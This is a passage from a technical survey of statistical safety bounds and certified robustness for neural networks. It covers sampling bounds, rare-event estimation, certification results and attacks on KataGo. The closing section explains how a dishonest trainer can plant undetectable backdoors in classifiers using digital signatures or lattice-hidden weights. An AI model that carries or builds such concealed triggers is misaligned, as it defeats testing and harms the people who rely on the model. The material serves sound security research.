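where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the n samples. With k = 0 this reduces to the zero-failure rule. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, give the two-sided version, which also bounds q from below and uses α/2 at each end. With no failures the lower bound is zero, and the upper bound at 95% confidence rises from 3/n to 3.7/n.

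Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler formula. With probability at least 1 − α,

q ≤ k/n + √(ln(1/α)/(2n)).

Hoeffding's inequality holds for the average of any quantity between 0 and 1, so it has to allow for the largest possible variance, that of a fair coin flip. The variance is much lower when failures are rare. Empirical Bernstein bounds estimate the variance from the samples, so they can be tighter in this case. Here are the upper bounds on the failure rate for 10,000 samples at 95% confidence.

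| Method | No failures | 3 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0 | 0.00058 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.00030 | 0.00078 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.00086 | 0.0016 |
| Hoeffding | 0.0122 | 0.0125 |

To support a bound of 10⁻⁶ with no failures, Hoeffding's inequality needs 1.5 trillion samples instead of 3 million.

The normal approximation gives the smallest numbers in the table, but they aren't valid bounds. If the true failure probability is 0.0001, then 10,000 samples contain no failures 37% of the time, and the approximation gives an upper bound of zero. The bound is therefore wrong at least 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates control policies learned by trial and error, rejects the approximation for this reason and uses Clopper–Pearson, whose coverage is guaranteed for every sample size and every true failure probability.

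### Why the number of inputs doesn't matter

None of these formulas contains the number of input dimensions, because each sample is recorded only as "failed" or "didn't fail", whether the input is five sensor readings or a full-size photograph.

A global check that treats the network as a black box is very different. Suppose the checker can only query f at chosen points of the unit cube, but knows that f has Lipschitz constant at most K in the L∞ norm. As in the one-dimensional example in the third section, a value of m at a queried point rules out failures within r = m/K of it. To prove f ≥ 0 everywhere, these balls have to cover the cube. Each has volume at most (2r)ᵈ, so the checker needs at least

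(1/(2r))ᵈ

queries. With fewer, some point z lies more than r from every query, and for a small enough c > 0 the function

g(x) = min(m, K‖x − z‖ − c)

equals m at every queried point, has the permitted Lipschitz constant and is negative at z. The checker can't tell it apart from a function that is m everywhere. This is the same kind of argument as before, with the failure hidden in the network instead of the distribution.

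| Input dimensions | Queries to cover the cube, r = 0.1 | Clean samples for p = 0.001 at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2,995 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 2,995 |
| 20 | about 10¹⁴ | 2,995 |
| 784 | about 10⁵⁴⁸ | 2,995 |

The verifiers in the earlier sections don't need to cover the input region with samples because they read the network's weights. Random sampling also avoids covering the region, but it supports a weaker claim, which allows failures on a share p of inputs and puts no limit on how bad they are. Marzari and colleagues point out this limitation in a result by the statistician Samuel Wilks. After enough random samples from a region, the tester can be confident that at most a small share of further samples will produce outputs below the lowest seen so far, but those outputs may be lower by any amount. The required sample size would be the same if the tent dropped to −1,000,000 instead of −1.

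### What the sample has to be like

The formulas assume that the samples are independent draws from the distribution in the claim, but consecutive video frames are not independent. Suppose a network fails in fog, fog occurs on 5% of days, and the testers record 1,000 frames on each of 10 days. They have 10,000 frames, but there is a 60% chance that none of them shows fog. By the zero-failure rule, they need about 60 days to be 95% sure of seeing fog, however many frames they record each day. *CORE-RL* therefore requires independence between whole episodes and counts each episode as one sample.

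The samples also have to be fresh. A network trained on them could memorise the right answers to all of them and fail everywhere else, and no adjustment to α would correct for that. Retesting is a problem even with new samples. If developers retest a failed network until it passes, a network with failure probability p has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts at 95% confidence. Comparing several candidates on one set of samples is less of a problem, provided the developers fix all the candidates in advance. With 1,000 candidates, dividing α by 1,000 keeps the chance of accepting any bad one below 5%, and the sample size for p = 10⁻⁶ rises only from 3.0 to 9.9 million.

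Repairs raise the same difficulty. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it makes the program. They see no way to gain high confidence in the fix except by running the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the fix. Retraining a network can change its output on any input, so tests it passed before retraining are weak evidence about how it behaves afterwards.

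Finally, something has to recognise the failures. Nazeri and colleagues call this the oracle, which can be a word filter, a trained classifier or a person. If the oracle misses 20% of failures at random, the bound supported by 3 million apparently clean samples rises modestly, from 10⁻⁶ to 1.25 × 10⁻⁶. But if it misses every failure of a particular kind, no number of samples will reveal them. False alarms are easier to handle. An oracle that wrongly flags one good output in 10,000 produces about 300 false alarms in 3 million samples, which people can check by hand.

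Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, correct for both kinds of error with

true failure rate = flagged rate × precision/recall,

where precision is the share of flagged cases that are real failures, and recall is the share of real failures that get flagged. For example, a flagged rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ with precision 0.5 and recall 0.8 gives a true rate of 1.25 × 10⁻⁵. The hard part is measuring recall, because it takes a representative collection of real failures, and the test is needed precisely because those are so rare.

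### Ultra-high reliability

Civil aviation regulators require a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour for some equipment. Two papers from 1993 argue that testing can't establish failure probabilities this low for software.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that is allowed to fail with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. If failures occur at a constant rate, the average time to the first one is about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies tested in parallel, it is 114 years. A program that processes n inputs, each failing independently with probability p, fails at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 10 inputs per second, ten hours contain 360,000 inputs, so the requirement becomes a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. By the zero-failure rule, testing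 this requires about 10¹⁵ inputs without a failure.

Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by asking what a tester should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. If the tester starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

A program that has run for t₀ hours without failing thus has an even chance of failing within the next t₀ hours. An even chance of surviving a billion hours takes a billion hours of testing without a failure. Testers who can't wait that long have to rely on strong prior beliefs. For example, a tester who has 1,000 hours available and wants a median time to failure of a million hours essentially has to believe before testing that the median is a million hours.

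One common shortcut, fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the falling failure rate, doesn't close the gap. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last fault that had to be removed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Frequent faults show up and get fixed first, so each further improvement takes longer.

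The other shortcut is to have several teams write the program independently and take a majority vote of the versions' outputs. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But the independence needs evidence. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, joint failures were far more common than independence predicts. When joint failures are rare, testing can miss the dependence. If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing will most likely show no joint failure, although the true rate may be 1,000 times what independence implies. A vote among several neural networks would need the same evidence, and similar training data is an obvious reason the networks might fail together.

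Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that receives inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If it gets one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough for the 10⁻⁹ requirement. Many classifiers can also run much faster in a test than in use. A network that processes 10,000 images a second can process 3 billion in three and a half days. But real images must also be collected and labelled, and at ten seconds per label, one person would need about four working years to label even 3 million.

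Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar shift in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), their look back after twenty years. Cheap computing had made far longer tests possible, but doubts about the test equipment and the oracle then limited what the results could support. They also deny ever setting a numerical ceiling, such as the 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ that others attributed to them. The limit depends on the system and on how much evidence someone can feasibly collect. For a requirement of 10⁻⁹ on a network with few inputs, a global proof may be more practical. However, as they noted in 1993, a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its environment and can itself contain errors.

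### Sampling where failures are likely

Plain sampling is also slow when the failure probability p is small. Estimating p with a relative error of 10% takes about 100/p samples, or 10 million when p is 10⁻⁵. Two families of methods reduce this number by producing failures more often and correcting for it afterwards. For both, the tester must be able to generate new inputs and compute how likely each is under D, at least relative to the others. In practice, this means D is a formula or a simulator rather than a fixed set of real inputs.

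Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution S and gives each failure the weight

w(x) = density of D at x / density of S at x.

The expected average of these weights, counting non-failures as zero, is the failure probability under D. For the tent, let D be uniform on [0, 1], and let S draw half its samples from D and half uniformly from [0.7, 0.700002]. About a quarter of the samples fail, each with a weight of about 0.000004, so the average is about 0.000001, the true failure probability. With 1,000 samples, the standard error is about 5% of that probability. Plain sampling would need around 330 million samples for the same precision.

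The saving from importance sampling depends on knowing where the failures are. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that a sampler which misses one failure region can give an estimate that is far too low, with no sign that it is wrong. The paper's example has one Gaussian input with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and failures in both tails. Suppose the system fails above 4 or below −3, but the tester knows only about the upper region and samples from a Gaussian centred on 4. With 10,000 samples, the estimate is about 0.00003 with an apparent error of 2%. The true failure probability is 0.0014, more than 40 times higher, because almost all failures are in the lower region, which the sampler reaches about once in 800 billion draws.

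Mixing in samples from D protects against this. If half of the 10,000 samples came from D, about seven would land in the lower region. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, turn such a mixture into a guaranteed upper bound. When S draws a share 1 − λ of its samples from D, no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − λ), and with probability at least 1 − α

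q ≤ Z + √(2V ln(2/α)/n) + 7W ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1)),

where Z and V are the average and the variance of the weighted failures. On a drone controller, a million samples gave an upper bound of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from plain sampling, when the true value was about 0.0137.

For very rare failures, the last term dominates. In the tent example, W is 2 and 1,000 samples give a bound of 0.017, although the estimate itself is accurate to 5%. With 1,000 plain samples and no failures among them, the bound would have been 0.003.

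A tester who treats the network as a black box can miss rare failures even when D is known exactly. Divide the input space into 1/p regions, each with probability p, and suppose the network fails on one of them, chosen at random. Running the network n times checks at most n regions, so any method misses the failures with probability at least 1 − np. Keeping that probability below 5% takes at least 0.95/p runs, which is within about a factor of three of the 3/p needed for plain sampling. A black-box method can guarantee a bound with far fewer runs only under some assumption about where the failures lie.

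One such assumption, which Arief and colleagues use for their own guarantee, is that making a failing input more extreme in every coordinate always produces another failure. This may hold in some driving scenarios, but there is no reason to expect it of an image classifier. Image classifiers also have too many separate failure regions to list. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) found that even a digit classifier with two layers of 20 neurons had a huge number of points that a reliable sampler would have to cover.

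### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting approaches the failures in stages. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted it to neural networks. Written for a property f(x) ≥ 0, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 inputs from D and compute f for each.
2. Keep the tenth with the lowest values, and call the highest value among them the new level.
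3. Copy the kept inputs at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy by a random walk of up to 1,000 small steps, rejecting any step that takes f above the level. The walk also rejects some steps to keep the inputs distributed as D would be below that level.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares kept at each stage.

Splitting divides a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ into six stages, each with probability one tenth. The random walks take about 50 million runs of the network, half as many as plain sampling needs for a 10% error. The advantage grows quickly for rarer failures. At 10⁻¹², splitting takes about 110 million runs and plain sampling takes 100 trillion.

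Webb and colleagues tested splitting on 500 properties of a small network that predicts car collisions. Exact verifiers had already shown that 172 of them could be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172, typically in about 3 seconds each. Plain sampling with 10 billion samples took about 3 minutes per property and missed 8 of the rarest violations. On an image classifier with 2 million parameters, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate and agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare the two.

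A violation found this way is a real counterexample. An estimate of zero is weaker evidence, because the method stops once its running estimate falls below a chosen threshold. The method also relies on f falling gradually towards the failures, and on the random walks reaching every failure region. The tent violates the first condition. Its f is 1 almost everywhere, so the lowest tenth of the samples is no closer to failure than the rest, and the method makes no progress. Webb and colleagues add that splitting may miss the counterexamples that matter when an adversary chooses the inputs, because those counterexamples can have almost no probability under D.

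Wang and colleagues replace f with a score learned from examples of normal and failing inputs, for problems where nobody can write down a suitable measure of closeness to failure. On misclassified digits, their average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of ordinary splitting with tuned settings. They also prove that if each stage's estimate is not too high on average, the final estimate is less than 1/δ times the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, even if the tester stops early. With δ = 0.05, an estimate of 10⁻⁵ implies with 95% confidence that the true failure probability is above 5 × 10⁻⁷. The theorem makes a large overestimate unlikely, but a safety claim needs an upper bound on the failure probability, which the theorem doesn't provide.

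## Combining ball proofs with a test set

Most papers on robustness combine proofs about balls with a sample of inputs and report a network's certified accuracy. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, define this as the share of validation images for which a verifier proves that the network is robust throughout the ball. It estimates

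P[F(x′) = y for all x′ in B(x, ε)], where (x, y) comes from D,

with F(x′) for the network's label and y for the correct label of x. This is one minus the failure share in the nested claim from the first section. The verifier proves the claim inside the brackets separately for each image, and testers estimate the probability by counting certificates.

### What 600 certificates out of 1,000 establish

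Suppose a verifier certifies 600 of 1,000 test images drawn independently from D. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of all images that it would certify is about 57% to 63%. If the verifier is sound, the lower limit also holds for the share of images whose balls are safe, but the upper limit does not, because the verifier may have run out of time on some safe balls among the other 400.

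Attacks give an upper limit on the share of test images for which a network is robust. For one CIFAR-10 network and an L∞ radius of 2/255, Melis and colleagues certified 65.1% of the images, and a standard set of attacks failed on 68.4%, so the true share for those images lies between the two. They trained this network to imitate a second one while keeping its interval bounds tight. On the second network, the attacks failed on 72.4% of images, but the verifier proved none of the first ten within 1,000 seconds each. With only ten images, the certifiable share could still be as high as 26% by the zero-failure rule. Even so, certified accuracy clearly depends on how easy a network is to verify as well as on how robust it is.

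The 60% is an average over images, so we can't tell from it whether the next image has a safe ball. The rate can also differ widely between kinds of image. In one experiment in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, a digit classifier was certified robust at an L∞ radius of 0.05 for 98 of 100 ones but only 78 of 100 twos.

### Certifying each input as it arrives

To learn about a particular image, the system has to run the verifier on that image. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes the usual procedure. An attacker may have moved a clean image x by up to r, and the system receives only the result, x̃. The system checks the ball of radius r around x̃, uses the label if it is constant there, and otherwise abstains. The ball contains x, so any label the system uses is the one x would have received. If the attacker's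 changes aren't symmetric, the system has to check the reverse changes. For example, if an attacker can insert words into a text, the system has to check deletions.

This guarantee applies to each answer separately, whatever distribution the inputs come from. An attacker may still be able to make the system abstain. But if the network gives the correct label everywhere within 2r of x, then the ball of radius r around any x̃ within r of x lies inside that region, and a complete verifier with enough time will certify it. Certified accuracy at radius r estimates how often the system answers correctly when nobody attacks. Certified accuracy at radius 2r gives a lower bound on how often it answers correctly under any attack within r.

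The computation needed per image depends on the method. A network with a known Lipschitz bound, like those of Leino and colleagues, needs a single run. For randomized smoothing, Zargarbashi and colleagues use 2,000 runs per image, 50 to choose the label and 1,950 to certify it. At 5 milliseconds per run, that is 10 seconds of computation, while a camera taking 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds per frame. Parallel hardware shortens the delay but doesn't reduce the total computation. Branch and bound can run until its time limit. Smoothing can also issue false certificates. If the chance of error is 0.1% per image, a million images could produce up to 1,000 false certificates on average.

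Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a cheaper check, ProxC, which approves an input if the network's score on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they run the full certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images and make sure that ProxC rarely approves the ones the certificate rejects. The aim is that, on average, at most 5% of inputs get approval after an attacker has changed their label. To allow for attacks, the approval rate for rejected images has to meet a stricter limit during calibration:

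Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ).

With σ = 0.5, this is 2.7% at r = 0.14 and 0.08% at r = 0.75. The calibration rule adds one failure to the count as a precaution, so with 500 images the rate can't go below 1/501, or 0.2%. The basic version of ProxC therefore can't work at r = 0.75.

On ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.14, full smoothing certified 70% of images with 2,000 runs, and ProxC approved 56% with 51 runs. The measured rate of false approvals was 2.3%. ProxC uses fewer runs but loses the guarantee for each input. It only limits an average, and the rate can exceed that limit for rare classes or after the distribution of clean images changes. The 5% limit is also a share of all inputs, so with 56% approved, up to 9% of the approvals could be false.

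### How the safe radius varies

Certified accuracy is measured at one radius, and which network looks better can depend on the radius chosen. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates each image's critical ε, the largest L∞ radius at which its ball is still safe. It uses a form of binary search, running a complete verifier at different radii until the critical ε is narrowed to an interval of width 0.002. Among the images included, the certified accuracy at a given radius is then the share whose critical ε is at least that radius.

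They did this for 12 digit classifiers, using the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images and leaving out any that a network misclassified. At radius 0.012, one network was robust on 100% of its training images and another on 93%. At radius 0.04, the first fell to 49% and the second to 66%.

For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the critical ε follows a bell curve. It also found no significant difference between training and test images. Bosman and colleagues conclude that the radii of a limited set of images may be enough to describe a network's robustness on unseen ones.

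The samples are too small to support much confidence in this. With 100 images, the test rejects a given log-normal curve only if the observed shares differ from it by about 14 percentage points or more at some radius. For two samples of 100, the difference must be about 19 points. The lower tail is especially uncertain because a sample of 100 contains, on average, one image from the most fragile 1%.

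An image's radius under one network is also a poor predictor of its radius under another. The average rank correlation between networks was 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, where 1 would mean that the images have the same order under both networks.

Finding one critical ε took about 12 verification queries and almost two hours, even for these digit networks. On a larger CIFAR-10 network trained with attacks, the verifier couldn't resolve any query for 62% of the test images. Bosman and colleagues excluded that network from further analysis.

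### Verifying many balls together

Testers usually verify the balls of a test set one at a time, although the network often processes similar images in similar ways. BaVerLy, the verifier in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification*, therefore groups images that have the same label and activate similar neurons. It analyses their balls separately through the first layers, then jointly from an intermediate layer onwards. If the joint proof succeeds, every ball in the group is safe. If it fails, the solver identifies a suspect ball, and BaVerLy checks that ball alone while continuing with the rest of the group. It uses the results from earlier groups to choose the size of the next one.

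BaVerLy is sound and complete, so grouping saves time without changing the verdicts. On sets of 100 images of the same class, it was 2.3 times faster on average than verifying the balls one by one, and in the best case it cut the time from 24 hours to 6. Sets with mixed classes have fewer similar images to group. The table gives the results for the first 100 test images, with L∞ balls.

| Network | ReLUs | Radius | Correct | Certified | One by one | BaVerLy |
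|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 5 layers of 100 | 500 | 0.03 | 92 | 84 | 11.7 hours | 4.9 hours |
| Digits, 6 layers of 100 | 600 | 0.03 | 92 | 80 | 18.9 hours | 11.8 hours |
| Digits, small convolutional | 3,604 | 0.1 | 88 | 69 | 27.9 hours | 19.3 hours |
| Digits, medium convolutional | 5,704 | 0.03 | 100 | 98 | 32.0 hours | 12.0 hours |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 7,144 | 0.001 | 50 | 49 | 4.0 hours | 2.4 hours |

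The last row shows why the denominator and the radius matter. The network is robust on 98% of the images it classifies correctly, but its certified accuracy is 49%. The radius is only a quarter of one brightness level, so if pixels have the usual 256 levels, each ball contains no image other than its centre.

A joint proof covers the balls in the group but not the space between them. Even the closest pair of images in the digit test set is 0.33 apart, so balls of radius 0.1 or less never touch. Merging the balls into one input box around the whole group works badly because the box includes many images unlike any in the group. In a test with 100 images, that approach proved at most two balls safe in ten hours.

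### Recent results

Current methods can certify more than half of CIFAR-10 images only at small radii. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, built Lipschitz-bounded networks with up to 2 billion parameters. Each certificate takes one run of the network. The table compares these networks with those of Melis and colleagues, certified by branch and bound, and with a smoothed vision transformer that Zargarbashi and colleagues certified using 10,000 runs per image.

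| Images | Norm and radius | Accuracy at radius 0 | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 2/255 | 79.2% | 65.1% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 53.7% | 35.8% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | L2, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | L2, 0.5 | 59.4% | 51.6% | Zargarbashi and colleagues |
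| ImageNet | L2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |

SortNet, an older network with a specialised Lipschitz architecture, achieves 40.4% at 8/255, which is better than the network in the table. The 81.7% result used additional computer-generated training images, and the best result without them was 73.2%. For larger changes, *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 32.7% on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 1.5.

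Results for different norms aren't comparable. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change equally, an L2 radius of 36/255 lets each change by at most 0.65 brightness levels, while an L∞ radius of 2/255 allows two levels.

Small differences between methods also mean little. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error is about ±0.9 percentage points, and the first network in the table beats its closest rival by only 0.5. Training choices can matter far more. That rival's published certified accuracy was 64.6%, but it reached only 59.8% when Melis and colleagues retrained it in their own setup.

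### Requiring only most of each ball to be safe

Certification would be much cheaper if a few failures in each ball were acceptable. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, replace the universal claim with

P[F(x + δ) ≠ y] ≤ ρ, where δ comes from R.

R is a distribution over small changes, such as the uniform distribution on the ball, and ρ is the share of failures allowed. This property is called probabilistic local robustness. Robey and colleagues argue that most adversarial examples lie in small regions of the input space, and that training against the worst case lowers ordinary accuracy to handle these rare points. They prove that in certain high-dimensional problems, the weaker requirement does not reduce accuracy. In experiments on CIFAR-10, they counted an image as robust if the network was right on 99% of its L∞ ball, and their training method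 beat the alternatives by six percentage points.

The weaker claim is also easy to test, since by the zero-failure rule 299 random changes without a failure are enough for ρ = 0.01 at 95% confidence. Applying this to a test set produces a claim with three percentages: the share of changes that are safe, the share of images for which this holds, and the confidence in the test. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, criticise such claims as hard to interpret, partly because someone has to choose and justify the extra thresholds.

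An attacker doesn't draw changes at random, however. Suppose that near a small colour photograph x, with 3,072 colour values, a classifier's margin is

f(x′) = 5 + Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ).

If each value changes independently and uniformly by up to 8/255, the increases and decreases mostly cancel. The standard deviation of the margin is

(8/255)·√(3,072/3) ≈ 1.0.

A failure requires the margin to fall by more than 5, which happens about three times in ten million draws, so the classifier easily passes with ρ = 0.01. But an attacker who darkens every value by 8/255 lowers the margin by 96. Even darkening them all by 0.42 of a brightness level changes the label. Randomized smoothing also uses random changes and gives a worst-case guarantee, but only for the smoothed classifier.

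The choice of R matters even without an attacker. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) defines the property relative to a chosen distribution of changes. In the example, independent noise in each pixel is almost always harmless, but a slightly dimmer lamp darkens all the pixels together and can change the label.

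## What happens when an adversary chooses the inputs

A distributional claim limits how often the network fails on inputs drawn from D, but an attacker has no reason to draw from D. If the attacker may submit any input in the domain X, the inputs follow some other distribution D′. If even one input x* fails, D′ can put all its probability on x*. Therefore

max over all D′ of P[f(x) < 0] = 1 if any input fails, and 0 if none does.

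For any p below 1, the claim "the failure probability is at most p under every D′" is true exactly when the global claim is true, so the value of p makes no difference. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) points out that the simplest attack is to find a single error and repeat it. A network that fails on half of D therefore has the same worst case as one that fails on a trillionth of it. To give a useful bound, the claim has to restrict the attacker, for example by limiting how far D′ can be from D.

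Finding that error may take work, though. For the tent network from the first section, which fails on an interval of width 10⁻⁶, someone who tries random numbers between 0 and 1 needs a million attempts on average. Someone who can read the weights needs a few lines of algebra. The function is made of straight pieces, so its lowest value lies at an end of the domain or at a point where a ReLU switches on. The biases put those points at 0.7, 0.700001 and 0.700002, and

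f(0.700001) = 1 − 2,000,000 × 0.000001 = −1.

### Retries, queries and weights

The weakest attacker can only retry with fresh draws from D. If the network fails on each draw with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 10⁻⁶, this is 0.1% after 1,000 attempts and 63% after a million. A distributional bound is useful against this attacker because the operator can use it to set a limit on attempts. A limit of 10,000 keeps the chance of a failure just below 1%. The limit has to cover all users together, because 1,000 accounts with 10,000 attempts each would almost certainly produce a failure.

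A stronger attacker sees each output before choosing the next input. How much this helps depends on the shape of the function, which p doesn't measure. For example, g(x) = x − 0.000001 on [0, 1] fails only below x = 0.000001, so under the uniform distribution it has the same failure probability as the tent. The attacker queries 0.5 and 0.4, finds that the straight line through the two scores crosses zero near the left end, and submits 0 as the third query. On the tent, the same attacker gets a score of 1 almost everywhere and may need hundreds of thousands of queries to find a failure.

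A trained network's output often moves gradually toward failure as the input changes, so an attacker can search step by step for an input that fails. Multilevel splitting uses this gradual change to reach failures too rare for random sampling to find, and an attacker can run the same algorithm.

An adversary with access to the weights can also compute gradients, which show directly how to change an input to lower the score. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions a point lies on. It made no errors on 20 million random points, so by the zero-failure rule its failure probability on such points is at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ with 95% confidence. But projected gradient descent, confined to the sphere and run for at most 1,000 steps, found misclassified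 points close to typical random points.

The table shows what a bound of p still guarantees against each attacker. The last column is for a nested claim with balls of radius ε.

| Attacker | Distributional bound p | Nested bound p |
|---|---|---|
| Submits n random draws from D | Success at most 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ | Success at most 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ |
| Moves one random draw from D by up to ε, knowing the weights | Nothing | Success at most p |
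| Submits any input, after seeing earlier outputs | Nothing | Nothing |
| Submits any input, knowing the weights | Nothing | Nothing |

"Nothing" means that the bound alone gives no protection. The attack may still be expensive for other reasons.

### Superhuman Go programs

Go is a good test of these distinctions because an opponent may steer the game into any position the rules allow. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself and plays far better than the best humans. Before each move it searches possible continuations, and the number of visits measures how much it searches.

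In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat the Go program KataGo. This adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights, which makes it an adaptive attacker. The first version won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too early. Once KataGo had a hand-written rule against early passes, the adversary lost all 1,000 games against it.

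The team then trained an adversary against the patched program, and this adversary found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

Training this cyclic attack took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, at which KataGo is superhuman. With 10 million visits per move, which take over an hour, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The adversary itself loses to amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from game records and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without anyone exploiting the weakness.

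In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its training games from cyclic positions. The original adversary then won none of its 50 games against a network from May 2023, even though that network used only 32 visits. This is a distributional result, where D is the set of games this particular adversary plays. After further training against the defended networks, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against the same network with 4,096 visits.

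*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. The first was training on more cyclic positions, which later KataGo networks had already done. The second was nine rounds in which an adversary and a defender took turns training against each other. The third was replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the architecture caused the vulnerability.

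| Defended program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, adversary trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

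The 91% comes from a new attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The others are variants of the cyclic attack. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against, but the networks don't carry over what they learned from one to another.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary used less than 5% of the defender's training computation, but its win rate stopped improving at 4% once the defender had 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. The obstacle is that finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defence over the nine rounds.

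### Failures that only the trainer can find

With the tent, reading the weights was enough to find a failure, but a dishonest trainer can plant failures that nobody else can find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a loan classifier. The bank tests it on fresh applications and finds it accurate. But the trainer can get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last bits of the requested amount, and could sell this as a service.

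The construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't feasibly produce one. The trainer treats each input as a message m followed by some unimportant digits z, and builds the public-key check into the classifier. If z is a valid signature of m, the classifier returns whatever label the trainer wants. Otherwise it behaves normally. To activate the backdoor, the trainer replaces z with the signature of m.

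Suppose signatures have 256 bits and each message has exactly one valid signature. A random z then activates the backdoor with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷, so a test set of random inputs will almost certainly not reveal it. But if the balls are large enough to allow any change to z, every input has a failing input in its ball, and the nested failure probability is 1.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that without the key, no polynomial-time algorithm can find an input where the original and backdoored classifiers differ, however it chooses its queries and even if it can read the backdoored network's weights. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Most of cryptography depends on the same assumption.

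Someone reading the weights might still notice the signature check and infer that the network has a backdoor. To prevent this, the same paper gives a second construction, for networks with one hidden layer of cosines. An honest trainer draws that layer's weight vectors gᵢ from a Gaussian distribution and trains only the output layer. A dishonest trainer draws the vectors so that, for a secret vector s, every product gᵢ·s is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then shifts each cosine by about half a period, which flips the sign of every hidden neuron and therefore of the output.

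Distinguishing these weights from honestly generated ones is as hard as certain lattice problems that post-quantum encryption relies on. The trainer can even follow the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. However, anyone who sees an input before and after the change can get s by subtracting one from the other.

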